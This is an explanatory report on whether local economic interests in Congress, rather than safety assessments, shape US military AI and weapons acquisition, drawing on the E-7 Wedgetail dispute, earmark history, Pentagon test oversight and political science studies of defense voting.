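# Will constituency politics rather than safety assessments drive military AI acquisition?

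## Who decides what weapons the US military buys, and where can local interests enter?

Each year, the US armed services request weapons, the President proposes a budget, and Congress decides what to fund. The money reaches every part of the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending and Your District* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $850 billion for fiscal year 2025, including $167.5 billion to buy equipment and $143.2 billion for research, development and testing. It also reports that the industry supplying the Pentagon includes more than 200,000 companies. A legislator's vote on a weapon may therefore affect a factory or an air base in their home state or district. Constituency politics here means decisions shaped by these local jobs, contracts and firms.

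The same cycle now funds military AI. This includes autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and decision-support AI, which analyzes data and suggests targets or plans to a person who decides. Testers, accident investigators and operators (the military personnel who use a system) can record whether they judge it safe and reliable enough to use. Congress has sometimes made the services buy or keep weapons they did not want, often where local jobs were at stake. The worry is that it would do the same with AI despite a safety warning.

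How much constituency politics, rather than safety assessments, could drive military AI acquisition depends first on who has the power to decide what. The E-7 Wedgetail, a Boeing radar plane, is a useful example because the Pentagon tried to cancel it in 2025 and Congress used almost every tool it has to keep the program going.

### From the service to the President's budget

A military service usually proposes a weapon to fill a gap between what national strategy demands and what the forces can do. *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (Davis, 2014) describes how such proposals were handled at the time. A council of senior officers from all the services ranked the requirements, the Pentagon fitted them into a budget, and the White House cut that budget before sending it to Congress. In a longer thesis, *Politics and Procurement* (2014), Davis, a Marine Corps pilot, argued that so many people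 take part in these decisions that no individual can skew the outcome. This is a generous view of the process, and Davis adopts it as a starting assumption, which leads him to treat nearly any change by Congress as a departure from what national defense requires.

The E-7 doesn't fit that assumption well, because the executive branch changed its mind about the plane twice. The Air Force wanted it to replace the E-3 AWACS, an aging jet that watches the sky for hostile aircraft and directs friendly ones. In 2024 Boeing won a $2.5 billion contract for two prototypes, the first of a planned fleet of 26, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail*. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, the Pentagon moved to cancel the program. An Air Force official said the cost of each aircraft had risen from $588 million to $724 million, according to Air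 Force Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*, and there were doubts about whether the plane could survive in contested airspace. The Pentagon planned to rely instead on extra Navy E-2D Hawkeyes, which are smaller radar planes, and later on sensors in space.

Legislators have no vote at this stage, but since 2017 Congress has required the heads of the services to send it lists of things they wanted and did not get in the President's budget. Those lists totaled more than $53 billion for fiscal 2026. A service that loses an argument inside the Pentagon can therefore reopen it in Congress, and may have wanted something that the Pentagon did not request.

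### What Congress can do to the request

Two sets of committees then take up the budget. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and recommends funding levels. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bill that provides the money. Individual members send requests to all four committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, members may ask for an earmark for a project at home, money for a particular program, or language that orders a report or withholds funds until the Pentagon meets a condition.

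For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Air Force asked for nearly $200 million for the E-7, presumably to wind the program down. The House Armed Services Committee added $600 million and its Senate counterpart $700 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Poised to Save E-7 Wedgetail in New NDAA*. By the end of July 2025, both appropriations committees had also added money, and Mesch (2025), in *DOD plans to cancel E-7A Wedgetail appear dead*, reported that the plan to cancel the program had all but failed. A congressional add is money that Congress puts into the defense budget without a Pentagon request. The E-7 money was an unusually clear example because the Pentagon had asked to end the program.

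The NDAA that emerged in December 2025 went beyond funding by forbidding the Air Force to spend anything on terminating the E-7 contract or shutting down the production line. It also contained a retirement bar, a law that stops a service from retiring a weapon or shrinking its fleet below a set number, which in this case was 16 E-3s. The War Zone's *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Program Cancellation Reversal Advances In Congress* reports that the Air Force could go lower once it had submitted a plan to Congress or taken delivery of enough E-7s to do the job.

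These prohibitions matter as much as the sums. The fiscal 2026 NDAA authorized $8 billion more than the administration had requested, but appropriators formally decide the funding (Breaking Defense, 2025). A retirement bar binds the service even without new money, and the service must find the cost of keeping old aircraft somewhere in its budget. In this case the appropriators did follow through, with a January 2026 bill that raised E-7 funding to $1.1 billion (Trevithick, 2026, *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet The Pentagon Tried To Cancel Gets Over $1B*).

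The President's initial budget request for fiscal 2027 again had no money to acquire the E-7. At a hearing in spring 2026, Representative Tom Cole of Oklahoma, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would happen if nothing replaced the E-3. Hegseth answered that the department had already sent the White House an amendment to restore the E-7. The amendment reached Congress in June and moved $1.55 billion to the program, $651 million of it from the Navy's Hawkeyes. The House committee accepted the E-7 money, refused the Hawkeye cut, and ordered the Air Force secretary to brief Congress on how many E-7s the service needs and when.

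Rep. Tom Cole's district includes Tinker Air Force Base, home to most of the E-3 fleet. *Cole Votes in Favor of National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), from his office, lists the termination ban and the retirement bar under the heading "Oklahoma Wins", next to $10 million for an E-7 operations center at Tinker. *Lankford Secures Major Oklahoma Wins in National Defense Bill*, from Sen. James Lankford's office, presents the retirement bar as protection for a Tinker unit. Cole was also confident about a further $55 million for the E-7 at Tinker, which Gaylord News reported as a matter of jobs and investment for the state.

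Press releases show that legislators expected credit at home for supporting the E-7, but not that this was why they supported it, let alone why majorities on four committees did. A group of former Air Force chiefs of staff and other retired four-star generals had also publicly asked Congress to reverse the cancellation. In March 2026, after Congress had already overruled the Pentagon, an Iranian missile destroyed an E-3 on the ground in Saudi Arabia. Air Force Times attributes the Pentagon's reversal to the war with Iran, while Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the reason unclear.

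### Earmarks, and what took their place

Local interest is easier to see in small items than in large ones. Before 2011 it usually took the form of an earmark, a line that directed money to a particular recipient, often with no competition for the contract. Davis's main example involves the contractor Digital Fusion and Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat from El Paso, Texas, who sat on the House Armed Services Committee. The company was based in Huntsville, Alabama, and had a branch near Fort Bliss, the Army base in Reyes's district.

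The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2008 that Reyes had inserted $2.6 million into the defense spending bill for a no-bid engineering contract with Digital Fusion at Fort Bliss. Five weeks after Congress approved the bill, company executives met Reyes at a private breakfast and gave him $24,000 in checks for his re-election. Both sides said the donations and the contract were unrelated and legal. The newspaper also reported that the company had received at least $31 million in earmarked contracts over five years, during which its executives gave more than $150,000 to lawmakers, including Reyes and three from Alabama.

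By Davis's count, Reyes obtained $7.95 million for the company from 2007 to 2010, and the yearly sum peaked at $2.6 million in 2008. The Pentagon had not requested any of it. Of the money in all the earmarks that Reyes sponsored or co-sponsored, about 90 percent in 2008 ($21.5 million of $24 million) and 85 percent in 2009 ($28.8 million of $34 million) went to projects in the district. Not all of this money was for weapons, or even for the military. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Silvestre Reyes*, a database listing, shows a $12.5 million parking garage for medical facilities at Fort Bliss as the largest item from 2008 to 2010, with border and water projects near the top.

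Davis insists that Reyes was ordinary, and his rankings partly support this. He was 188th of 435 representatives by dollars earmarked in 2008 and 143rd in 2009. Davis also says that the share of the money going home was about average, but gives no figures for other members. Reyes said that he chose projects with the leadership of Fort Bliss. Davis objects that this put a base commander's wishes ahead of the Pentagon's priorities, but it also means that some people in uniform wanted the project.

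By then, earmarks had become an embarrassment. Their number reached 15,000 in 2005, and from 2007 Congress required their sponsors to be named. In early 2011, with President Obama threatening to veto any bill that contained earmarks, both chambers adopted a moratorium. Members found other ways to direct money. That year the House Armed Services Committee set up a $1 billion fund to which members could attach amendments. Senator Claire McCaskill's staff found that 115 of the 225 amendments revived old earmarks, and they were dropped after a public outcry. Using a broader definition of earmarks, the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste still counted $9.5 billion of them in that year's spending bills. Sponsors were no longer named, so Davis concluded that the moratorium had made the practice harder to see without ending it.

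Congress has since brought formal earmarks back under tighter rules. The sponsor must name the recipient, explain the purpose and certify that neither they nor their immediate family have a financial stake. The recipient cannot be a for-profit company, which rules out defense contractors. These rules do not apply to congressional adds, because Congress does not classify them as earmarks and nominally requires the Pentagon to award the money by competition, or to programs that have won competitions before.

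*Backdoor Earmarks in the FY2026 Pentagon Budget* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, examines how much passes through that gap. It counts 1,090 adds for procurement and research in the fiscal 2026 defense bill, worth almost $34 billion. Only 32 seem to match amendments from the House floor, where sponsors must give their names. The Pentagon had requested no money for the projects behind 822 of the 1,090 adds, which made up 75 percent of the adds and about 52 percent of the dollars. Cuts elsewhere in the defense budget paid for at least $25.5 billion of the total. Navy aircraft depot maintenance lost $55 million that year and Air Force flight training lost $20 million, but nobody outside the committees can match a given cut to a given add.

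Sometimes few companies compete for this money. Representative Elise Stefanik of New York listed added funding for the Army's Black Hawk helicopter among the "defense wins" for her district and region, and said it would fund research with a thermoplastic that Collins Aerospace makes in Rome, New York. Roll Call (2025) reported that the political action committee of Collins's parent company had given $10,000 to Stefanik's campaign committee. The practice continues in the current bill, for which the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an increase of $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transport planes for the Air National Guard.

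Local economic interests and safety can also favor the same purchase. Representative Susie Lee of Nevada took public credit for $30 million that Congress added for a system meant to keep Black Hawk crews from crashing when they fly through dust and darkness. The Army had requested no money for the system that year. Lee had met with its maker, Sierra Nevada Corporation, and the company's political action committee had contributed to her campaign.

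### Who judges safety, and can any of them stop a purchase?

The most independent judge is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, and Hegseth cut it sharply in 2025. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program cannot begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan in writing. These tests must take place in realistic conditions, and computer simulation alone is not enough. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in roles they would also fill in combat. The director then sends the same report to the Secretary of Defense and the four congressional defense committees, assessing whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A separate section of the Code requires live-fire tests of how well a system survives attack or how lethal its munitions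 are.

Full-rate production cannot begin until testing is complete and Congress has the report, but the report does not have to be favorable. The director can delay a weapon by withholding approval of a test plan, and can embarrass its backers with a negative report, but others decide whether to buy it. The Pentagon may also build a weapon at a low rate, or send it into operational use, before the final production decision. The director then need only report "as soon as practicable". The E-7 has not reached this stage, and all seven aircraft on contract are development models.

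Each service also has its own test agency, which runs trials and answers to the service that wants the weapon. Accident boards investigate crashes once a system is in use, and commanders decide whether to ground a fleet based on the board's findings. Operators know the system most directly but have the least formal power. A pilot can report a fault up the chain of command or describe it to Congress, but has no say over the contract.

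Autonomous weapons go through an extra review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before fielding. DOT&E sets standards for realistic testing and evaluates the systems under its oversight, but does not sign the approval.

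On paper this is the one real veto in the system, since a refusal stops the weapon. It has large gaps, however:

- Defensive weapons that intercept incoming attacks on bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people.
- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review too.
- The whole directive leaves out cyber tools, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, and so most decision-support AI.
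- The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service notes.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) could not tell whether no weapon had needed the review or officials had waived it. Either way, in the policy's first seven years, a legislator who wanted a particular autonomous weapon would not have had to overcome a rejection.

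Congress can give a safety finding more force than the Pentagon's rules do by withholding money until the testers are satisfied. The same committees that receive reports from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, also add money to the budget beyond what the Pentagon requested.

### Four questions to ask of each case

An override is a decision that goes against a recorded preference of a service or a recorded safety assessment. Blaming one on constituency politics takes more than a factory in the right district, and four questions separate the cases:

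1. Did the service or its operators object on record?
2. Was the objection about safety, or about cost or need?
3. Did the decision go against it?
4. Did local interest make the difference, or did strategy, the service's own enthusiasm or the executive branch?

A tester's report or an accident board's finding also counts as a record, but a service's failure to request something does not. The Army's failure to request Digital Fusion's work was not an objection to it, and the same is true of most of the 822 unrequested additions in fiscal 2026. Some additions fund things that a service wanted but lost in the budget process. Taxpayers for Common Sense traced about $3.9 billion of the $34 billion in additions to the services' own lists.

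Timing can also show whether Congress went against an assessment. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, Congress added $40 million for a type of quantum computing that IonQ was developing, and IonQ won contracts from the money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later declined to advance IonQ's proposal in a competition to design a working machine. Congress could not have defied that decision because it had already added the money, though the decision makes the spending look like a poor bet. This will often happen with new technology, because funding tends to come before much testing.

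The E-7 is a closer example, because Pentagon leaders objected on record and Congress went against them. They objected on grounds of cost and need, and also doubted that the plane could survive near a capable enemy. That doubt bears on the crew's safety, but officials raised it as a reason to prefer satellites and Hawkeyes, and it did not come from a tester who had found the aircraft unsafe to fly. Oklahoma's interest and the retired generals' appeal both favored the plane, and the public record does not show how much each influenced Congress. The war with Iran came too late to affect those votes and can help explain only the Pentagon's own reversal in spring 2026.

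Most of the known disputes between Congress and the services, like the one over the E-7, are about need, so they are probably a poor guide to how Congress would treat a safety warning. Need is a question of priorities within a limited budget. Reasonable people disagree about it, and there are usually retired generals on both sides. The Constitution allows legislators to overrule the Air Force on how many radar planes to buy, and voters rarely punish them for it. A finding that a weapon hits the wrong targets is a factual claim, and if Congress ignores it and people die, there will be a dated, written record of the warning.

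The remedies also differ. When a service says it has enough of a weapon, the only remedy is to stop buying it, which takes work away from the factory. A safety problem can often be repaired, and the repair may bring the same factory more work. A legislator can then support the testers without hurting the district where the factory is. Safety and local interests conflict when the repair requires a long halt in production or when no repair exists.

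Safety warnings do not necessarily fare better. They might fare worse, because test reports are technical, sometimes secret, and much easier to overlook than a general who testifies that the Army has enough tanks. A safety warning may also never compete with local interests, because the service that wants the weapon can disregard its own testers without help from Congress.

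## Do district jobs and contractor money change how Congress votes on weapons?

Political scientists have been testing this since at least the 1980s, usually by checking whether legislators from places that receive a lot of defense money vote for more of it. Most have found that party and ideology affect recorded votes far more than local defense money does. Local interests seem to matter more in districts with little other industry and in decisions made without a recorded vote, such as how committees fill in the details of a spending bill.

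### How a contract could turn into a vote

The theory of distributive politics starts from the fact that a weapons contract brings wages and profits to a few places, while taxpayers nationwide share the cost. If a program that nobody needs costs $1 billion a year, each American pays about $3 for it, too little for most people to write to Congress about. The people who work on it have a much stronger reason to write, because they may lose their jobs if it ends. Their representative therefore has a strong reason to defend the program, while the other 434 have only a weak reason to oppose it, especially if they have programs of their own to protect.

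Contractors can win a program more defenders in Congress by spreading its suppliers over many districts, a practice called political engineering. The Spectator cites the F-35 fighter as an example, describing its production as intentionally dispersed across dozens of states. A wide spread does not prove a political motive, because the prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and chooses the subcontractors) also has to find suppliers with the right skills at the right price. The political scientist Rebecca Thorpe notes in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that earlier researchers had speculated about the motive but lacked reliable data on subcontracts.

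To see how many votes local work could move, suppose a program is worth $1 billion a year. In the House, 200 members will vote for it and 195 against it regardless, because of party and ideology. The remaining 40 will vote for it if any of the work is in their district, and against it otherwise. The program needs 218 votes. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2026), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, estimate that one local job costs about $330,000 of defense spending, so the program would support roughly 3,000 jobs.

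| Where the work goes | Money per district | Jobs per district | Undecided members won over | Votes for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One district, chosen at random | $1 billion | 3,000 | 0 or 1 | 200 or 201 |
| 40 districts, chosen at random | $25 million | 75 | about 4 | about 204 |
| 200 districts, chosen at random | $5 million | 15 | about 18 | about 218 |
| The districts of 18 undecided members | $56 million | 170 | 18 | 218 |

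Only 9 percent of the members are undecided, so a contractor that scatters the work at random sends most of it to members who would have voted the same way without it. Scattering it over 200 districts barely saves the program, and only if 15 jobs can win a vote in a district of around 760,000 people, which is hard to believe. Placing the work in undecided members' districts is much more effective, but the contractor would have to know who was undecided, and setting up suppliers can take years, while the House faces election every two years.

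Spreading the work has another drawback. Park and colleagues found that counties receiving defense money through subcontracts had smaller and shorter-lived employment gains than counties receiving the same amount through prime contracts.

Even an effect big enough to save a program could be hard to find in voting data. In an example where a program's work is spread across 200 randomly chosen districts, about 55 percent of the members from those districts vote for it, compared with 46 percent of other members. In a House of 435, that gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Accounting for each member's party and ideology could make the effect easier to detect.

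Many votes are not close enough for such influence to change the outcome. Thorpe lists a May 1993 amendment to cut $1.2 billion in extra defense spending, which the House rejected 244 to 188. Thorpe also lists an amendment from that September to take $1.5 billion from the ballistic missile program, which the House rejected 272 to 160. To win, the amendments' supporters would have had to switch 29 votes in May and 57 in September.

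### Party, ideology and local money on recorded votes

Early researchers expected local defense spending to influence more than members' votes on local projects. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes a theory in which politicians start by defending local spending and end up supporting what the Pentagon wants in general. If the theory is right, local spending would make members less likely to overrule the military services, because they would vote for what the Pentagon requests. Evidence that defense money makes members hawkish therefore doesn't show that it leads them to overrule the services.

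Most of the voting studies found even this general effect to be weak. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 bomber found that ideology explained more than local economic benefits did. James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in studies of votes on strategic weapons (1990) and on the Strategic Defense Initiative (1991), Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Kenneth Mayer, in his 1991 book on the politics of defense contracting, also doubted that contractors could win many votes by spreading subcontracts across districts.

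In any case, the B-1 had wide support in the Senate. In July 1983 senators voted 68 to 30 to set aside an amendment by Senator Kennedy that would have deleted funding for the B-1B and given more to the stealth bomber, according to Voteview, an online archive of roll calls. About 20 senators would have had to switch sides to keep the amendment alive.

*Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels 1991) found a clearer local effect, on total defense spending rather than on a single weapon. Bartels used three House votes on the fiscal 1982 defense appropriation, the first of Reagan's military buildup, to estimate how much each of 108 representatives wanted to spend. Their constituents' views came from a national survey from the 1980 election, in which an average of 19 people per district placed themselves on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing defense spending to greatly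 increasing it.

A one-point difference in average local opinion went with a difference of almost $13 billion in what the representative wanted to spend, on a budget of just under $200 billion. An extra $1,000 per person in Pentagon spending in the representative's state went with $7.7 billion more, and being a Republican went with $3.9 billion more. The figure for local spending is larger than the one for party partly because $1,000 per person is such a large difference, more than the entire appropriation divided by the US population. Only a state with an exceptional concentration of bases and plants would differ from another by that much. The $7.7 billion estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about $0.5 billion to $15 billion.

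Public opinion had the largest overall effect. Bartels calculated that public demand for a buildup added almost $17 billion to the appropriation, and that all but $1 billion came from a general response by members, including those with very safe seats. Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran in late 1979, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a month later, and 107 of the 108 districts favored higher spending. Legislators were responding to voters, or to the same events as the voters, which is different from protecting local jobs. But Bartels thought that local economic interests had also shaped local opinion.

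Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, compared how members of Congress voted on ballistic missile defense in the 1990s with which bills they cosponsored, a less visible kind of support. Each member received a score from 0 to 1 on each measure. A district counted as having a local interest if it received more than $100 million for missile defense work, or was close enough to a research site for the site's workers to live in the district.

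On House votes, Republicans scored 0.50 higher than Democrats with the same ideology rating. Members with a local interest scored 0.02 higher than those without one, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Campaign contributions from defense companies had no clear effect on votes, but they predicted cosponsorship. On that measure, the House member who received the most scored 0.52 higher than one who received nothing, while party and local interest made no clear difference. However, all the factors together explained only 4 percent of the variation in House cosponsorship, and contributions had no such effect in the Senate as a whole, which weakens this evidence.

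Jarvis argues that members vote with their party because an opponent can use a vote against them at the next election. They do quieter favors for donors, such as cosponsoring minor bills, which few people notice. Missile defense is an extreme case, however. It had been part of the Republican platform since Reagan revived the idea in 1983, so few undecided members were left for local money to win over. More members would be undecided about a weapon that does not divide the parties.

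### Dollars, dependence and where the money ends up

Thorpe argued that earlier researchers had measured districts' dependence on defense money badly, because they generally treated the money as equally important wherever it went. A plant with 2,000 workers matters more to a representative from a rural area where it is the largest employer than to one from a big city with many other employers. Thorpe therefore counted the facilities of major weapons companies, such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon, in each district and combined that count with population density, using low density as a sign of a less diverse economy.

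*Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State* (2014), a UW Today interview, reports that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from the areas that relied on it most. Party remained important. Across three Congresses and 1,305 observations in Thorpe's data, Republicans averaged 0.88 on a 0-to-1 scale of support for defense spending, and Democrats averaged 0.41. Most Republicans were already near the maximum, so local dependence on military spending had more room to raise support among Democrats.

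Thorpe's list of economically reliant districts in 2005–06 includes the district of Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who later helped save the E-7. The district had eight defense facilities and about 260 people per square mile. The list also includes Alaska, which had 13 facilities and two people per square mile. But population density is only a rough guide to economic diversity, and Alaska has oil and fishing as well as defense.

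Few districts have a large stake in weapons work. In the contracts that Thorpe tracked, the average district received $151 million in prime contracts, but the median district received nothing and one district received $17.6 billion. Subcontracts reached more districts, but the median district had only one. Districts in the Gunbelt, the defense-heavy states mostly in the South and West, received an average of $205 million, compared with $63 million elsewhere. If contractors put political engineering above everything else, the work would be spread far more evenly.

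Prime contract data may also mislead researchers about where local interests lie. Firms have had to report subcontracts since 2011, and Park and colleagues found that over 70 percent of the money paid to subcontractors goes to a different state from the prime contractor's, and about 90 percent to a different county. Prime contract data can therefore miss a member's stake in a weapon whose electronics are made in the district, or exaggerate the stake of a member whose district has the prime contractor's office when most of the jobs are elsewhere. Such errors tend to make a real effect on votes look smaller than it is. Bartels had only state totals and called the measures rough.

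Comparing members of the same party can also hide a local effect. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, points out that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, but that Republicans supported it more by the 1980s. Meanwhile, the South, where much defense industry had developed, was becoming Republican, and the Democrats' core areas in the urban Northeast and Midwest were losing some of their share of that industry. If the parties chose their positions partly because of where the money went, some of the apparent influence of party is actually the influence of local economies.

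Benjamin Fordham raises a related challenge in *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), which examines key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. He argues that earlier researchers counted only what constituents gained by selling goods and services to the military, and ignored their economic stake in the wider goals of national security policy. He also argues that the effect of ideology on congressional voting changed enormously over the period, which is a problem for accounts that treat ideology as the main explanation.

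These are good reasons to suspect that local interests matter. But they mostly concern slow changes in how much a party or region supports military spending and action abroad. General support for the military does not explain why a member of Congress would fight to keep a specific weapon the Army wants to retire.

### Decisions without a recorded vote

Some of the most clearly local proposals never get a roll-call vote. For the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Representative Jodey Arrington, whose Texas district includes the B-1 base at Dyess, proposed banning certain cuts to B-1 squadrons until September 30, 2030. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker* shows that the House agreed to the amendment by voice vote, in a package with many others. The House kept no record of how individual members voted, so a study of roll calls would miss the amendment. Most congressional adds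 are even harder to see, since very few seem to match any House floor amendment.

Researchers who study committees instead of floor votes disagree about how much federal money a committee seat brings to a member's district. PoliSciData's *Why Do Congress's Top Pork Packers Get More?* summarizes work by Berry and Fowler, who compared spending in the same member's district with and without a given seat. Most seats brought no extra money. The exception was chairs of Appropriations subcommittees, whose districts got more from the programs those chairs oversaw.

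Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020), in *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, replied that total spending is the wrong measure because factors other than the committees' choices also affect where money ends up. They looked directly at appropriations for military construction and found that committee positions had a strong effect. Local favoritism is probably easier with military construction than with weapons, because each project, such as a hangar or barracks, has an obvious location.

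Committee studies also have to account for reverse causation. A representative from a shipyard town has good reason to ask for a seat on Armed Services, so the committee's members would come from districts with more contracts even if they had no influence over where contracts went. Carsey and Rundquist (1999), in *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, examined whether seats bring a state contracts or contracts bring it seats. They also found that states with Democrats on a defense committee received more military procurement awards. Jarvis thought that self-selection explained why members of House Armed Services supported missile defense more than their colleagues did. Berry and Fowler avoid much of the problem by comparing each member with themselves over time, but they use the broad spending totals that Hammond and Rosenstiel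 criticize.

A committee may change the Pentagon's plans for reasons other than serving its members' districts. In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (1991) examined committee work and floor votes, including case studies of the Trident submarine and the MX missile, and disputed the common view that Congress hurts the national interest when it intervenes in defense policy.

### Do contributions buy votes?

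Cause and effect are just as hard to separate with campaign money. A defense company may give to members because they already agree with it, in which case the votes lead to the donations. Bronars and Lott (1997) cite an earlier study of Senate votes on trucking deregulation that could not rule out this explanation.

Contractors' donations cannot explain much of the House vote on the fiscal 2024 NDAA, because the vote split almost perfectly by party. *Polarized Defense* (Knights, 2025) reports only four exceptions on each side. The main disputes were over the Pentagon's abortion policy and medical treatment for transgender service members rather than weapons. Knights also found that from 1989 to 2022, House members with more extreme voting records were more likely to oppose the NDAA, and this tendency grew over time. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favors a more restrained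 US foreign policy, reported a "stark correlation" between contractors' donations and votes for the fiscal 2024 bill, but such a simple comparison can be misleading when votes follow party this closely.

Contractor contributions may have more influence over small, specific favors. *Partisan Pork* cites a 2013 study in which Rocca and Gordon found a strong correlation between contributions from defense companies' political action committees and earmarks for the defense industry. This fits Jarvis's result on cosponsorship, because in both cases a member can help a company without persuading the whole House. But donors may have chosen members who would have helped them anyway.

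Heavy lobbying also does not always mean a conflict with the military services. *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit from $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that six large contractors spent about $21.2 million on lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Those lobbyists promoted many of the major weapons that the Pentagon favored in its own budget. If a company and a service want the same weapon, lobbying for it does not override the service, though it could help both of them overcome a critical test report.

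### Who gets the contracts when spending surges?

Political influence might affect not only votes for weapons but also where the government places the work. Two studies of sudden wartime spending give different impressions of how often influence decides the location.

During World War II the federal government spent $196 billion on military supply contracts and another $31 billion on new production facilities. *The arsenal of democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2018) compared the contracts each state received with its industrial capacity in 1939 and its probability of deciding the 1944 presidential election. Existing manufacturing capacity alone explained more than 60 percent of the variation in contracts between states. Electoral importance explained little or nothing, and states with members on the key military and appropriations committees had no significant advantage.

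Politicians tried to influence the choice of plant sites during World War II. Donald Nelson, who headed a commission that chose sites, recalled "platoons of Senators and Representatives" descending on it. Politics or peacetime goals shaped some decisions, such as giving contracts to southern shipyards that performed worse than those in the East. But business executives ran most of the agencies in charge, and converting an existing factory was usually the fastest way to produce weapons. Rhode and colleagues warn against drawing general lessons from a war in which national survival seemed to be at stake, and they note that most studies of Roosevelt's New Deal spending do find some political targeting.

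Ağca and Igan (2023), in *The Lion's Share*, studied the surge in defense spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Firms that lobbied received defense contracts worth about one third more than firms that did not, and firms that made campaign contributions or had political connections on their boards also did better. The increase went mainly to firms with limited ability to support the Pentagon's efforts efficiently, rather than to those best able to expand production, and it appeared when contracts received less scrutiny.

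Their data do not prove that the connections caused the awards. *The Lion's Share* (2022), the working-paper version, says that information-sharing could still play a part, with lobbyists telling officials what their firms can supply. An early draft, Ağca and Igan (2015), found no similar effect for contracts from other federal agencies, so these firms' advantage seems to have been specific to the Pentagon.

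This is consistent with the World War II study, which compared states and looked for electoral motives. Politics may have little effect on which state makes a weapon and still influence which firm gets the contract. That influence may not run through Congress. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, found that employing former military personnel in management raised the value of a firm's defense contracts by around 40 percent. A company that hires a retired general may be gaining influence with the officers who buy weapons, without help from a legislator.

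### Votes and test results

The studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Local money rarely seems to decide a recorded vote on a major weapon once the parties have taken sides. It probably has more influence on members whose districts depend on it and on committee decisions that few people follow. The evidence on politically connected firms suggests that money and access also matter more when scrutiny is weak.

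None of this research measures safety. The voting studies score members by whether they supported a weapon or more defense spending, so support for a weapon that testers praised counts the same as support for one they condemned. The contract studies record who received money, but not whether the product worked. A proper test would check, for weapons with dated test reports, whether members with local jobs at stake were slower than others to withdraw their support after a bad report.

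Jarvis describes the closest case in the voting studies to a safety finding weighed against district jobs. In the spring of 1998, an Army missile interceptor called THAAD failed two more flight tests, and national newspapers reported a fifth failure in a row. Lockheed Martin was developing it in Sunnyvale, California, and Raytheon had a smaller share of the work in Anaheim. Congress cut about $294 million from THAAD that year, although it had given missile defense as a whole more than the President requested in each of the previous three years. The comparison is imperfect because the tests showed that the interceptor was unreliable, not that it endangered its crews, and the failures were front-page news. Members who supported missile defense could also accept the cut without abandoning that goal, since Congress gave a large increase to a Navy program with the same purpose.

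## When has Congress made the services buy or keep weapons they did not want?

Congress has repeatedly paid for tanks, transport planes and submarines that the Pentagon was trying to stop buying. It has also kept the A-10 attack aircraft flying for 12 years after the Air Force first asked to retire the whole fleet. But it has let some very large programs end, including the F-22 fighter, despite claims that tens of thousands of jobs depended on them. In nearly all of these disputes, the Pentagon objected that a weapon cost too much or that it already had enough, not that the weapon was unsafe.

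### Tanks from Lima, Ohio

In early 2012 the Army's chief of staff, General Ray Odierno, told the House Armed Services Committee that the Army had more than enough M1 Abrams tanks. According to Davis, it owned over 5,300, and roughly 3,000 of them sat idle at a base in the California desert. Odierno wanted to halt tank work from 2013 to 2016 and resume in 2017 with a newer model. He said this would save more than $3 billion. If Congress refused, the Army would have to take "28 tanks that we simply do not need".

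The halt would have temporarily closed a plant in Lima, Ohio, which the government owns and General Dynamics operates. The plant employed nearly 700 people, down from about 1,100 a few years earlier, and the mayor said it contributed about $100 million a year to the local economy. Ohio's senators, a Republican and a Democrat, and Representative Jim Jordan defended the tank money, and all three said they were acting for national security.

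Congress added $255 million in fiscal 2012 to upgrade 49 tanks and $136 million in fiscal 2013 to upgrade 33 more. For fiscal 2014 the House Armed Services Committee added another $168 million, although the White House had objected to "unneeded upgrades". These sums total $559 million, less than a fifth of the saving Odierno claimed. Davis does not explain how the Army calculated that saving.

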